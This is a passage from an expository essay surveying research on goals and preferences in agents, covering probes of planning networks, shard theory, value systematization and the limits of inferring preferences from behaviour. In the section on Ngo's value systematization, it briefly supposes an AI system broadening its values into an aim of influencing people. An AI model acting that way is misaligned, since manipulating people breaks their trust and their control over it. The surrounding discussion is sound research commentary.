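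The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. The researchers gave it the position after each of the two moves, and in 97 per cent of the lost puzzles it rated the position after the right move higher. The network doesn't make this comparison when it chooses a move, so its choice can go against its own estimate. Similarly, someone who flinches behind glass has the information that she is safe but moves anyway. Finding a plan inside an agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

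### Can an agent intend something without planning?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a model-free agent can intend an outcome without planning. They compare such agents to Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking, in contrast to the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2, though they warn that psychologists dispute this division. After training, the agent looks up an action for its current situation, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. Drivers still change gear intentionally, so a lack of deliberation doesn't rule out an intention.

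Ashton and Franklin apply a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They suggest that if training rewards an agent for an outcome, the reward could count as the agent wanting that outcome. Training made the action more likely because the action tended to lead to the outcome, so perhaps the agent also acts because of something like a belief.

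This is close to the argument from the punch and has the same weakness. The training history explains why the agent acts as it does, but doesn't show that anything in the agent now stands for the outcome. Ashton and Franklin concede that they may be stretching the idea of belief too far. They also say that such an agent may count as intentional only when taken together with the environment that trained it, much as Kenton and colleagues say about thermostats and their designers. The agent would then not have the intention by itself.

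The comparison with human habits doesn't help much either. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who allows that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even if long ago. An agent that has only ever looked up its actions has never formed an intention, unlike the driver, who once set out to learn to change gear.

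Their best suggestion is to look for disappointment. Many of these agents also estimate how much reward is still to come. If the estimate falls when an outcome doesn't occur, the agent may have intended that outcome. This is at least a fact about the agent's present state. But an estimate of 0.5 could reflect an even chance of a reward of 1 or a certain reward of 0.5, just as Rosa and Karim's different attitudes gave the same product. A fall in the estimate shows that things are going worse than expected, but not which outcome the agent was trying to achieve.

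"Model-free" is also a poor guide to which agents this argument covers, because it describes how an agent learns, and the Sokoban agent learned to plan anyway. Researchers found that agent's plans and changed them, which is better evidence of its goals than its reward is. For an agent that only looks up its actions, Ashton and Franklin's argument supports describing it as if it had goals, but little more.

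### A false belief or a missing goal?

An agent that fails to reach a goal may not have that goal, or it may have the goal but be wrong about the world. If a man says he is going to the station but turns left when the station is on the right, we could find out more by asking him to draw a map. If he draws the station on the left, he is probably wrong about where it is. If his map is correct, he may not be going to the station, or he may have misread the map.

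In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read such a map from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a text grid, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The text always showed the whole grid. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

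The probe took a few of the model's activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was on that square. It was right about 70 to 76 per cent of the time. The decoded maps usually placed the model and the goal close to their real positions, but blurred them over several squares and often left out walls. A simple linear probe was right only 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent for the larger one, so the larger probe may have computed some of the answer itself rather than reading it from the activations.

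Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

They also report how often a move that was wrong on the decoded map was right on the real grid. We can combine the two rates to estimate what happened to every 100 moves on the largest grids.

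| | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the real grid | 66 | 13 |
| Wrong on the real grid | 13 | 8 |

The 13 moves at the bottom left look like the result of false beliefs. The 8 at the bottom right fit neither the real grid nor the decoded map, so they could come from a missing goal, poor planning or an error in the probe. But another 13 moves were right on the real grid and wrong on the decoded map, so the map makes as many moves puzzling as it explains. Across all the grid sizes, the real grid accounts for about 87 per cent of the model's moves and the decoded map for 82.5 per cent. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, we would expect the map to account for more moves than the real grid.

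Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from reducing the blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. But every extra position gives a move another chance to count as right, so the number of moves explained would probably have risen even if the extra positions were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

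There is also little evidence that the model acts on the decoded map. The researchers took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run to the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Copying at the text is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and copying just before the answer may only replace the move it has already chosen. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map was also harder to decode, while the next move was easier. The model can refer back to the text of the grid while it reasons, so perhaps it doesn't need to keep an accurate map, just as a fielder who can watch the ball doesn't need to remember its path.

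The model's behaviour is better evidence of a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. When there was a key but no door, it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of trials, but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it has both a goal and a heuristic that sometimes leads it off the shortest route.

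### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that any of these methods can measure goals objectively. Behavioural scores such as MEG depend on how someone chooses to describe the agent, its options and its possible goals. Suppose two mice are racing for the same cheese, and one runs away from it to mislead the other. If we treat the other mouse as a fixed part of the environment, the bluffing mouse looks uninterested in the cheese. To recognise the bluff, we would have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too long to carry out.

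They are right that the scores depend on these assumptions, as the reflex robot's score did when we added a second goal. But the example shows only that a simple model can give the wrong answer. The first mouse is still either bluffing or not, even if we have trouble finding out which.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the mouse doesn't avoid this problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal states. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

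The experiment doesn't support a conclusion this general. Its networks sort data points and take no actions, so they have no outcomes to pursue. The probe also had to find one code that worked across hundreds of separately trained networks. Networks can do the same task through different mechanisms, so no single code may fit them all, but we can still examine a particular agent and find out what drives its behaviour, as Bush and colleagues did. Similar structures do sometimes recur, since Taufeeque and colleagues found their results again in four other independently trained networks.

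Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracks how far the animal has got through a task. A mouse might use this sense of progress to find its way to a reward without representing the reward. Someone who searched its brain for a representation of the reward would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the mouse had no goal. This is a good reason not to treat a failed search as proof that an agent lacks goals, especially since researchers can only probe for what they have thought to look for.

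Another objection is that probes depend on researchers' interpretations. When researchers decide that a pattern of activations means "a box will leave this square to the right", they might be reading their own ideas into it. The best reply is that an interpretation can make predictions that turn out false, and the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the activations mean. Bush and colleagues' interpretation predicted that adding certain numbers to the activations at certain squares would make the agent push a box the long way round and still solve the level. When they intervened on the final layer, this happened 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent with random numbers.

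That reply is enough to show that a state guides an agent's actions, but not always which goal the state represents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If all the cheese it has seen was yellow, changing its internal state might send it to a different piece of yellow cheese, which would fit either goal. We could offer it white cheese and yellow soap and see which it chooses. But if the mouse has never had to tell cheese from other yellow things, its choice may depend on which cue is stronger that day, and it may not have had either goal in particular before the test.

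## How could reflexes develop into goals?

A mouse that has never had to tell cheese from other yellow things may not have the goal of getting cheese, but it could still acquire that goal. Similarly, someone with only a reflex could notice what she keeps doing, work out what it achieves, and start to pursue that outcome in other ways. Several writers on AI alignment think goals generally develop from heuristics in this way, in both people and artificial agents. Others doubt that goals ever replace heuristics so neatly, or think people mostly learn to plan by copying each other. Most of the debate has taken place in forum posts, and it contains much more conjecture than evidence.

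### Noises in the forest

Ruthenis gives the most detailed account in *Value Formation*. The agent in his model starts with heuristics that link situations to actions. These can work fairly well, but a complicated environment will contain situations that none of them fit. Ruthenis assumes the process shaping the agent then adds a planner. The planner takes the agent's world model and a target, such as a room at 20 degrees, and finds the actions that would bring the world closest to the target.

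The agent may have no concept of what the process rewards, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes, so the planner may be unable to target it. And if the planner took over completely, the agent would lose everything its heuristics had learned, because none of that is in the world model. A process that only makes small, immediate improvements wouldn't cause such a loss. Ruthenis therefore thinks the heuristics control the planner at first. For example, pain sets its target, and fear stops it from considering certain plans. The planner begins to study the heuristics only later.

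In the discussion of the post, he describes someone resting at night in an unfamiliar part of a forest. She hears crunching nearby, feels alarmed and gets ready for a fight, without understanding why. If an animal then attacks her, she can look back and put the rule into words: beware of sounds like this at night. She can now use the rule even when she hears no crunching. She can avoid camping beside a waterfall, which would drown out the sounds, and she can teach the rule to her child, who has never been attacked. She might also learn to watch for similar warning signs in a dispute with a bureaucracy.

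So far she knows the rule but not what it is for. Ruthenis calls her response a contextual behaviour and the outcome it serves, such as not being ambushed by a predator, a contextual goal. If she works out this goal, she can pursue it in ways the rule doesn't cover, such as noticing strange smells or silent movements in tall grass. She can also tell when the rule doesn't apply. In a forest she knows has no predators, she can ignore the crunching and go back to sleep.

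She would probably still feel alarmed, though. Ruthenis says that in such a forest the fear would arise and the person would dismiss it. So the reflex hasn't turned into a goal. She has both a reflex and a goal, and they can conflict, as they do when someone flinches behind glass.

### Finding the goal

To find the contextual goal, the planner can imagine situations, see when the heuristic would respond, and work out what would happen if the agent obeyed it. It then looks for something that the heuristic keeps close to a particular value. The forest reflex may exist because it helped people survive, but survival also depends on disease, food and luck, so the reflex's effect on survival is hard to detect. Its effect on whether animals take her by surprise is much clearer, so Ruthenis would expect her to settle on avoiding such surprises as the goal.

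However, this method favours outcomes that are even closer to the response. Crunching determines whether she is awake and looking around more reliably than it determines whether anything surprises her. But the goal "Be awake when something crunches" barely does more than describe the reflex, and it gives her no reason to notice smells. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a similar bias towards earlier outcomes.

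She can do better by considering several heuristics together, which Ruthenis calls value compilation. Suppose she also hangs her food from a tree at night. The goal of being awake can't explain this habit, but the goal of keeping predators away explains both. Ruthenis thinks that once she has adopted this shared goal, she will stop caring about the habits themselves. If she moves to a country where hanging food attracts bears, she will store it some other way. His own example is a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows. The man concludes that he really values high status, and later exchanges the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne without regret.

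Someone who repeats this process could go from avoiding predators to avoiding death, and then combine that aim with concern for her family and tribe into a goal as broad as human prosperity. Ruthenis offers this as a toy model of how a human value could develop, and doesn't test it. Training by reward can produce planning, as it did in the Sokoban network, but that isn't evidence that the network found its goals by studying its older heuristics.

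### One goal or many?

Ruthenis expects repeated compilation to lead towards a single goal, because an agent whose heuristics took turns directing the planner would keep undoing its own work. Consulting a long list of rules would also be too slow in an emergency, and the rules would be useless in a place without familiar cues. Turner replied that he didn't see why the heuristics would lose control to the planner. He expects many human concerns, such as going home or making people happy, to carry over to new surroundings without merging into anything larger.

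Turner seems to be right that an agent can avoid undoing its own work without having a single goal. Suppose someone likes both diamonds and ice cream, and always values one diamond at a hundred ice creams. She can't be led to lose money through a circle of trades, because her exchange rate never changes. Her utility function is what Turner calls a "contextual yardstick" for trading one thing against another, not a third thing she wants. Ruthenis similarly concedes in *Value Formation* that a person's taste in fruit and her opinion of the Oxford comma may never combine, in which case she just has to give each some weight.

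Even an agent with a few stable goals might not keep them separate from the rest of its mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if the agent has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The delivery robot's goal-directedness is clean, because changing the address changes its destination without affecting its driving skills. He calls goal-directedness "messy" if it comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, so that we can't easily separate the agent's goals from its beliefs and abilities.

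Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two equally capable men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals, but he enjoys doing the work efficiently. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because he will cage the animals gently and the work will distress him. His compassion is both a value and a habit of attention, so he can't set it aside while he earns the money.

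Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere between clean and messy. They can reason about how to do a task they have never tried, but they also find themselves taking a cookie as they pass the jar. He also gives a good reason why development might stop at this point. An agent with limited time and a familiar environment benefits from keeping many of its heuristics. For example, a bond trader with well-trained instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, even though the same instincts would fail her in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith admits that the distinction between clean and messy isn't fully clear to him, but his middle position fits what we have seen of boxers better than the idea that agents develop steadily towards pursuing one goal.

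### Juice, shards and the missing middle

Turner's doubts about a single goal come from shard theory, which he developed with another alignment researcher, Quintin Pope. A shard is an influence on decisions, shaped by past rewards and active only in certain contexts. According to the theory, human values are made of shards, so a person's love of her friends and her taste for sugar both began as simple responses that led to reward.

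The standard example is a baby who has learned to grab and drink juice in front of her. One day she happens to turn round, sees juice behind her, and drinks it. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, so she becomes more likely to turn when her world model represents juice behind her. After many such events, she has a collection of responses connected to her idea of juice, called a juice shard. When she later learns to make simple plans, the juice shard favours plans that end with her drinking juice, and it competes with other shards, such as one for playing with adults.

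In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope says that values influence which plans a person thinks of and let him compare them. Someone thinking about how to get his mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her out, but not of an explosion that throws out her body. Pope doesn't count every habit of thought as a value. A programmer might happily let a pill change which programming language she was best at, but she would want to remain a good person. He thinks the difference depends partly on which tendencies other people encourage in us and partly on which ones we endorse ourselves.

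Critics object that shard theory leaves out the most important step, which is how the rules it starts with, like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", become shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. The theory seems to move this problem inside the agent's head without solving it. Turner has agreed that there is a substantial gap.

The juice example doesn't show that the baby has a goal. Turning round when the juice is behind her could be another habit, like the one that made the third rat look like a planner, except that its cue comes from her world model. We would have better evidence of a goal if someone hid the juice under a blanket for the first time and she pulled the blanket away.

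Shard theory also assumes that people learn most of their values. Pope says the genome specifies the cortex's layout at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour. Geoffrey Miller has objected that many human values are highly heritable. This is compatible with the theory, because genes could affect what a child finds rewarding and so what she learns to value. But two people with similar experiences might then develop quite different shards.

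### Old values as special cases

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI alignment, thinks that accounts based on shards underestimate how much a person's values can change when she tries to make sense of them. In *Value systematization*, he describes how an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

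For example, someone might start out valuing honesty for its own sake, along with kindness, fairness and much else. She then becomes a utilitarian and decides that these all matter only because they increase welfare. Her values are now simpler, but she starts to lie when a lie would do more good. Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and "conservatism", his term for keeping the values one already has. Utilitarians give simplicity a lot of weight, but nearly everyone gives it very little when it comes to food, and people rarely feel any need to bring their tastes under one principle.

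Ngo mainly worries that an AI system might do the same with values that people approve of. For example, it might broaden an interest in forming emotional connections with people into an aim of influencing them. He also describes values becoming narrower, as when someone who wanted a successful career comes to want one particular achievement. He accepts that all this is very speculative. Because the theory allows values to become either broader or narrower, nobody can test it until it offers a way to predict which will happen.

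Ruthenis raised a different problem in the discussion of Ngo's post, where he also moved away from his own earlier model. If an agent values three things for their own sake, why would it rewrite itself to value some fourth thing that explains them? He now thinks that people just translate their values into broader terms when they reason about larger matters. If e is a broad state of the world and u is the utility of the details someone cares about, then the broad state has the value

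u′(e) = E[u | e].

Suppose Lena cares only about whether her brother is happy, and assigns a value of 1 if he is and 0 if he isn't. If he has an 80 per cent chance of being happy when jobs are plentiful and a 50 per cent chance when they are scarce, then plentiful jobs are worth 0.8 to her and scarce jobs 0.5. So she campaigns for job creation. An ideal agent would remember that she was doing this for her brother, but Ruthenis thinks people often forget such reasons and come to care about the broader goal for its own sake.

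We could test whether this had happened to Lena much as Adams and Dickinson tested their rats. Suppose her brother retires, and his happiness no longer depends on the job market. If she stops campaigning, she only ever wanted jobs for his sake, but if she carries on, and isn't doing it for anyone else she knows, she has acquired a new goal.

Ngo replies that broader ideas often change the narrower ones, so the process is more than translation. He mentions people who believe that it is right to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from several people towards one, that it is wrong to push someone in front of the trolley, and that there is no moral difference between using a lever and using one's hands. Unless they find some other difference between the cases, they will have to give up one of these beliefs, which will change their values. This explains why someone might want to systematize her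 values. But many people notice such conflicts and go with whichever feeling is stronger at the time, so the wish to resolve them may be a habit of people who like philosophy.

### Do people copy their plans?

All these accounts assume that a general ability to plan grows out of simpler responses within one mind. On a rival account, at least where people's long-term plans are concerned, what we call planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people learn from each other. A teenager who looks at colleges in her last year of school seems to be pursuing a long-term goal, but she may be doing it because everyone around her does, or because she wants to be the kind of person who goes to college.

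The account applies the same idea to someone who orders a cake a week before she wants to eat it. The delay makes it hard for reward learning to connect the order with the reward. It is more plausible that she learned from other people to order food in advance. Such practices look goal-directed because people who had useful ones succeeded and gained status, and others imitated them. On this view, an animal as clever as a human that cared less about social approval would get very good at dealing with its immediate surroundings but would never learn to plan far ahead.

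It is very plausible that people copy many of their plans, and reward learning does work poorly over long delays. But the main evidence for the stronger claim is introspection, which is unreliable here for the same reason as a person's explanation of why she ducked. The claim also doesn't easily explain the flexibility that Carlsmith describes. If the bakery closes down before the cake is ready, the customer will phone another bakery, bake a cake herself or ask a friend to bring one, and she needn't have seen anyone else deal with a closed bakery. The Sokoban network also learned to plan without anyone to imitate, though only within one small puzzle. Copying may better explain why people order cakes and apply to colleges than how they cope when something goes wrong.

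### Was the goal there all along?

Ruthenis writes as if the planner discovers what the heuristics were for. The example of the woman who wakes up when she hears crunching and hangs her food from a tree shows how much there is to discover. At least three goals could each explain both habits, and they would lead her to act differently in situations that the habits don't cover.

| Possible goal | A tame, harmless bear comes into the camp | A path where she might sprain her ankle | A vaccine against a deadly disease |
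|---|---|---|---|
| Keep predators away | Drive it off | No reason to avoid it | No reason to have it |
| Avoid injury | Leave it alone | Avoid it | No reason to have it |
| Avoid death | Leave it alone | No reason to avoid it | Have it |

Looking at more of her habits would help, but mostly by ruling out goals that are too narrow. If she also avoids steep paths, for example, keeping predators away can't be the whole explanation. But a goal that is too broad, such as avoiding death, will usually explain the new habit as well, because so much of what people do helps keep them alive.

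So she may have to supply part of the goal herself. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, the forum writer tsvibt (2022) suggests that people get many of their values this way. A person looks at what she has done, asks what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by doing it, and adopts the answer as her goal. The coherent agent is a fiction, since her past behaviour may have come from reflexes, imitation and accident, but the goal influences what she does from then on.

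One of tsvibt's examples is the fear of snakes. Infants pay special attention to snakes but don't clearly fear them, while perhaps 40 per cent of adults say they do. A child might notice that snakes hold her attention, infer that they must be important, and guess that they are dangerous. But infants also pay special attention to faces, and few grow up to fear them. As tsvibt acknowledges, the hypothesis doesn't specify how people choose between possible interpretations, and without that it could explain almost any outcome.

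Better evidence supports the more modest claim that people's choices affect their later preferences. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe an experiment that psychologists have repeated in various forms for more than 60 years. People rate some items, choose between pairs of them, and then rate them again. The ratings of the two items in a pair usually move further apart. Some of this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. A woman who slightly prefers one mug to another might happen to rate them equally at first, choose the one she likes better, and then rate them more accurately the second time. Experimenters can allow for this by having other people rate the items twice before choosing.

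People can also build an apparently orderly set of preferences on an arbitrary starting point. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* reports an experiment in which students considered prices based on their social security numbers before they valued several goods. It concludes that the same person could value a bottle of wine at 10 dollars or at 30, depending on accidents like these. Yet the students valued the goods sensibly relative to each other, so their valuations were only partly settled beforehand. Valuing wine is very different from working out the purpose of a reflex, but something similar may happen when a person interprets her own habits. The habits may rule out some goals, and accidents may decide between the rest.

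Ruthenis's example of spiders in *Value Formation* supports this. Someone enjoys looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them, but has an urge to flee if one comes near. If she grows up where spiders are rare, she may decide that she likes them, and try to suppress her fear if she later moves somewhere full of them. If she had grown up among spiders, she might have decided that they were interesting but too frightening to like. Her three responses are the same in both cases, so they can't determine by themselves which value she ends up with. Ruthenis thinks she could correct for some of this by going back to her original urges and starting again. But he admits that several final goals may be consistent with the same heuristics, in which case the woman in the forest could understand her habits perfectly and still have no answer about the vaccine.

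## What preferences does an agent that runs on heuristics have?

A person's choices might show what she wants even if her habits don't. Economists infer preferences from choices, a method they call revealed preference. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear for the same price, they conclude that she prefers the apple, without having to ask her or study how she thinks.

This works only if she chose what was best by her own standards. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) note in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Taken literally, their choices reveal a preference for paying more. They much more likely want to pay less and have made a mistake, but to say so we need to assume something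 about how they choose.

We can misread people's preferences if we assume that they usually take the best option and sometimes slip at random, much as Orseau and colleagues do when they test for goals. The assumption is fine for a customer who overpays for electricity one year in ten. But if she overpays every year because she always picks the supplier whose name she recognises, we'll wrongly conclude that she likes expensive electricity.

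### Does she duck because she wants to be hit?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They split an agent into a reward function R, which says how good each action is for the agent in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the agent's policy π if

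p(R) = π.

We can observe only the policy π, and any reward function fits π if paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Rosa's ducking shows how different the pairs can be. As before, being hit lowers her reward by 10, ducking lowers it by 1, and ducking avoids nine blows in ten. The chance of a blow is 0.8 when she sees a fist coming and 0.02 when she sees a hand going up to wave. The table gives the average reward for each action under four explanations of her behaviour.

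| Explanation | Fist: duck | Fist: stay put | Wave: duck | Wave: stay put | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes being hit | −1.8 | −8 | −1.02 | −0.2 | Takes the highest number |
| She likes being hit | 1.8 | 8 | 1.02 | 0.2 | Takes the lowest number |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |
| She wants to act as the rule requires | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest number |

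In every row, Rosa ducks at the fist and ignores the wave. But catching the fist before it reached her would help her only if the first row is right. In the second row it would deprive her of something she likes, and in the others she wouldn't care.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. Suppose she buys a padded helmet and tells everyone that she hates being hit. Someone who liked being hit and always did the worst thing for herself would do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn from behaviour. A bet distinguished Rosa from Karim only because we assumed that both would bet sensibly.

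Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether Rosa likes being hit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can turn the first row into the second by reversing the sign of the rewards and making the planner choose the lowest reward instead of the highest, which adds almost nothing to the program's length.

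The explanation on which she wants nothing does even better. If a pair fits π, we can produce π by applying its planner to its reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. And once we have π, we need only add "the reward is always zero" to get a pair that fits. If we write this pair as (p_π, 0), then for every other pair (p, R) that fits,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small number that depends on the programming language. The true explanation can therefore at best roughly tie with the claim that Rosa wants nothing and follows a rule.

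Armstrong and Mindermann think that a sensible account of a person's preferences will usually be more complex than its rivals, not just equally complex. It has to include the size of each of her biases, such as why an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. It also has to separate tastes from mistakes, and people in different cultures draw that line in different places. They offer this as a conjecture, and someone could always invent a programming language in which the sensible account is short. But even if the accounts were only equally complex, simplicity would not be enough to pick out the sensible one.

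Someone who wants to help Rosa could hurt her by choosing the wrong row. Physicists manage a similar problem when they divide what happens into laws and starting conditions, but a physicist loses little by choosing the wrong division if both lead to exactly the same events.

To rule out the second row, we need an assumption about what counts as wanting something or as acting reasonably. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Our definition of a goal, an outcome that an agent's actions are selected to bring about, contains one. Under this definition, someone whose every action helps to prevent a blow can't have the goal of being hit.

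This rules out the absurd cases, but the ordinary ones are harder. A smoker who says he wants to quit may care a lot about his health but have little self-control, or he may care more about cigarettes and have a habit of telling doctors what they like to hear.

Looking inside an agent can help us identify its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice stays in, either because she wants his money and has worked out that he probably doesn't have four tens, or because she wants to seduce him by letting him win and has concluded from his manner that he does have them. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. However, her brain states aren't labelled, so we would first have to find out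 what they represent.

### When we already know the goal

Even if we knew what an agent wants and that it always chooses rationally, we might be unable to predict what it would choose in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that picks one of two treatments and wants patients to do well. It knows exactly how well each treatment works in its current patients. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level.

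The example has five equally common types of patient. Types 1 and 4 already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. The table shows which patients on the drug would do well according to each of two sets of beliefs the AI might have.

| Type of patient | Treatment A, correct beliefs | Treatment B, correct beliefs | Treatment A, other beliefs | Treatment B, other beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
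| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who do well | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The two sets of beliefs are the same for types 1 and 4, because the drug changes nothing for them. They also give the same predictions for patients who don't take the drug. But the AI has never seen the other types with this blood pressure, and which treatment it chooses depends on what it believes about them.

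Sometimes we can rule out a choice. If nine patients in ten already had this blood pressure, and treatment B helped all of them while A helped none, then B would help at least 90 per cent of patients on the drug and A at most 10 per cent. An AI that knew this would have to choose B. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, its past behaviour doesn't let us rule out any choice.

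We can infer even less about the AI's beliefs if we are slightly wrong about its goal. In the original example, the AI could believe that B's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher. Suppose instead that it aims at its own idea of health, which at least 90 per cent of the patients who look healthy to us meet. The range then widens to between 64 points lower and 82 points higher. If we know nothing about how its idea of health relates to ours, we can't infer anything.

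These results apply to agents that choose by consulting something like a world model. A reflex can be easier to predict because we only need to know what triggers it.

### One mechanism, two sets of preferences

We could tell the door robot with a table from the one with a world model by opening them up, because they worked differently. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* describes a harder case, in which two theories agree about how the agent works but disagree about what it prefers.

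A customer is choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant, and leans slightly towards the eggplant. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always found less tasty than Xi'an noodles. Now she leans towards the Xi'an noodles. Experiments have found this pattern in many kinds of choice. Her switch looks irrational, since she was never going to order the Lanzhou noodles.

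Andrew Howes and colleagues explain such choices by supposing that people have fixed preferences they can't see clearly. Each time the customer thinks about a dish, she gets a rough estimate of how much she likes it. When she notices that the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than a similar dish, she gets some evidence that they are good. On this theory, she preferred them all along, and the longer menu helped her find out.

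Aronowitz adapts a rival theory from the philosopher Thomas Icard, who thinks the readings need not come from a fixed ranking. Balls dropped through rows of evenly spaced pegs pile up in the shape of a bell curve, though nothing in the device represents one. Similarly, the customer's preferences may just be her tendency to get certain readings in certain circumstances.

Both theories use the same equations and predict the same orders. According to Howes and colleagues, the customer's preferences are consistent, but she sometimes orders a dish she doesn't prefer. In the theory adapted from Icard, she always orders what she prefers, but no single ranking describes her preferences. A friend ordering for her should choose the Xi'an noodles if the first theory is right, but would have to ask which menu she had seen if the second is right.

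Aronowitz doubts that we can easily settle this. Decision theory describes ideal agents only by what they do in each situation, so it doesn't tell us which part of an imperfect agent is its preferences. A fixed ranking is the simpler explanation for someone whose choices hardly vary, and a tendency is simpler for someone erratic, but most people are in between. If researchers found an explicit ranking in the customer's brain, Aronowitz would count that against the tendency theory, but wouldn't count a failure to find one against the fixed ranking.

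The choice is easier for a simple reflex. A hidden ranking of being hit and being missed would add nothing to our explanation of why Rosa ducks, so a tendency is all we need. A tendency to duck isn't a preference by our definition, because it doesn't rank outcomes across different situations.

### Cookies and astronauts

Scott Alexander, who invented the blue-minimizing robot, suggests a way to tell such tendencies from preferences. He imagines being on a diet and feeling tempted by a cookie. If the cookie weren't in front of him, he would feel no urge to press a red button that teleported one from the shop into his stomach. He would happily press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him, he wouldn't be upset later that he had eaten one cookie fewer. Alexander concludes that he has an urge to eat the cookie but no preference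 for eating it.

He contrasts this with a boy who wants to be an astronaut. The boy would press a button that made him an astronaut, and would avoid a button that removed his wish to become one, because without the wish he would never become one. If someone distracted him and he missed the deadline to apply, he would be angry.

The red button isn't quite a fair test, since people who are tempted by cookies usually want to taste them. If the button gave Alexander the taste, he might well feel an urge to press it. The green button seems to test whether a person approves of what she wants, rather than whether she wants it. Someone who can't afford champagne might be glad to lose her liking for it, even though she still prefers it to beer.

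Approval can also change from day to day. A commenter on Alexander's essay points out that the wish to read a favourite website is unwelcome before a job interview and welcome afterwards. It can differ between people too. A boxer might press a button that removed his ducking reflex, while a pedestrian with the same reflex would want to keep hers in case a branch fell.

The forum essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* draws the line elsewhere, counting anything as a desire if it leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both, whether or not the agent approves. On this view, someone can desire both to get up early and to stay in bed. The essay treats these desires as real parts of how the brain chooses, as distinct from descriptions of how someone seems to behave. The pull of the cookie is then a desire, but ducking by reflex isn't, because the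 person never considers staying put.

This seems more accurate than Alexander's test as a description of what moves someone. It is less useful for deciding what that person would thank us for, which is closer to what Anna Salamon means by goals, as distinct from urges. She describes Joe, who is proud of his ambition but spends his study time doodling and looking out of the window. Salamon thinks Joe may care about success as much as he says, even though revealed preference suggests he would rather doodle. In her view, people are bad at connecting their goals to the dull steps those goals require. She says people are no better at researching hospitals for themselves than for their parents, and we don't conclude from this that they are indifferent to surviving.

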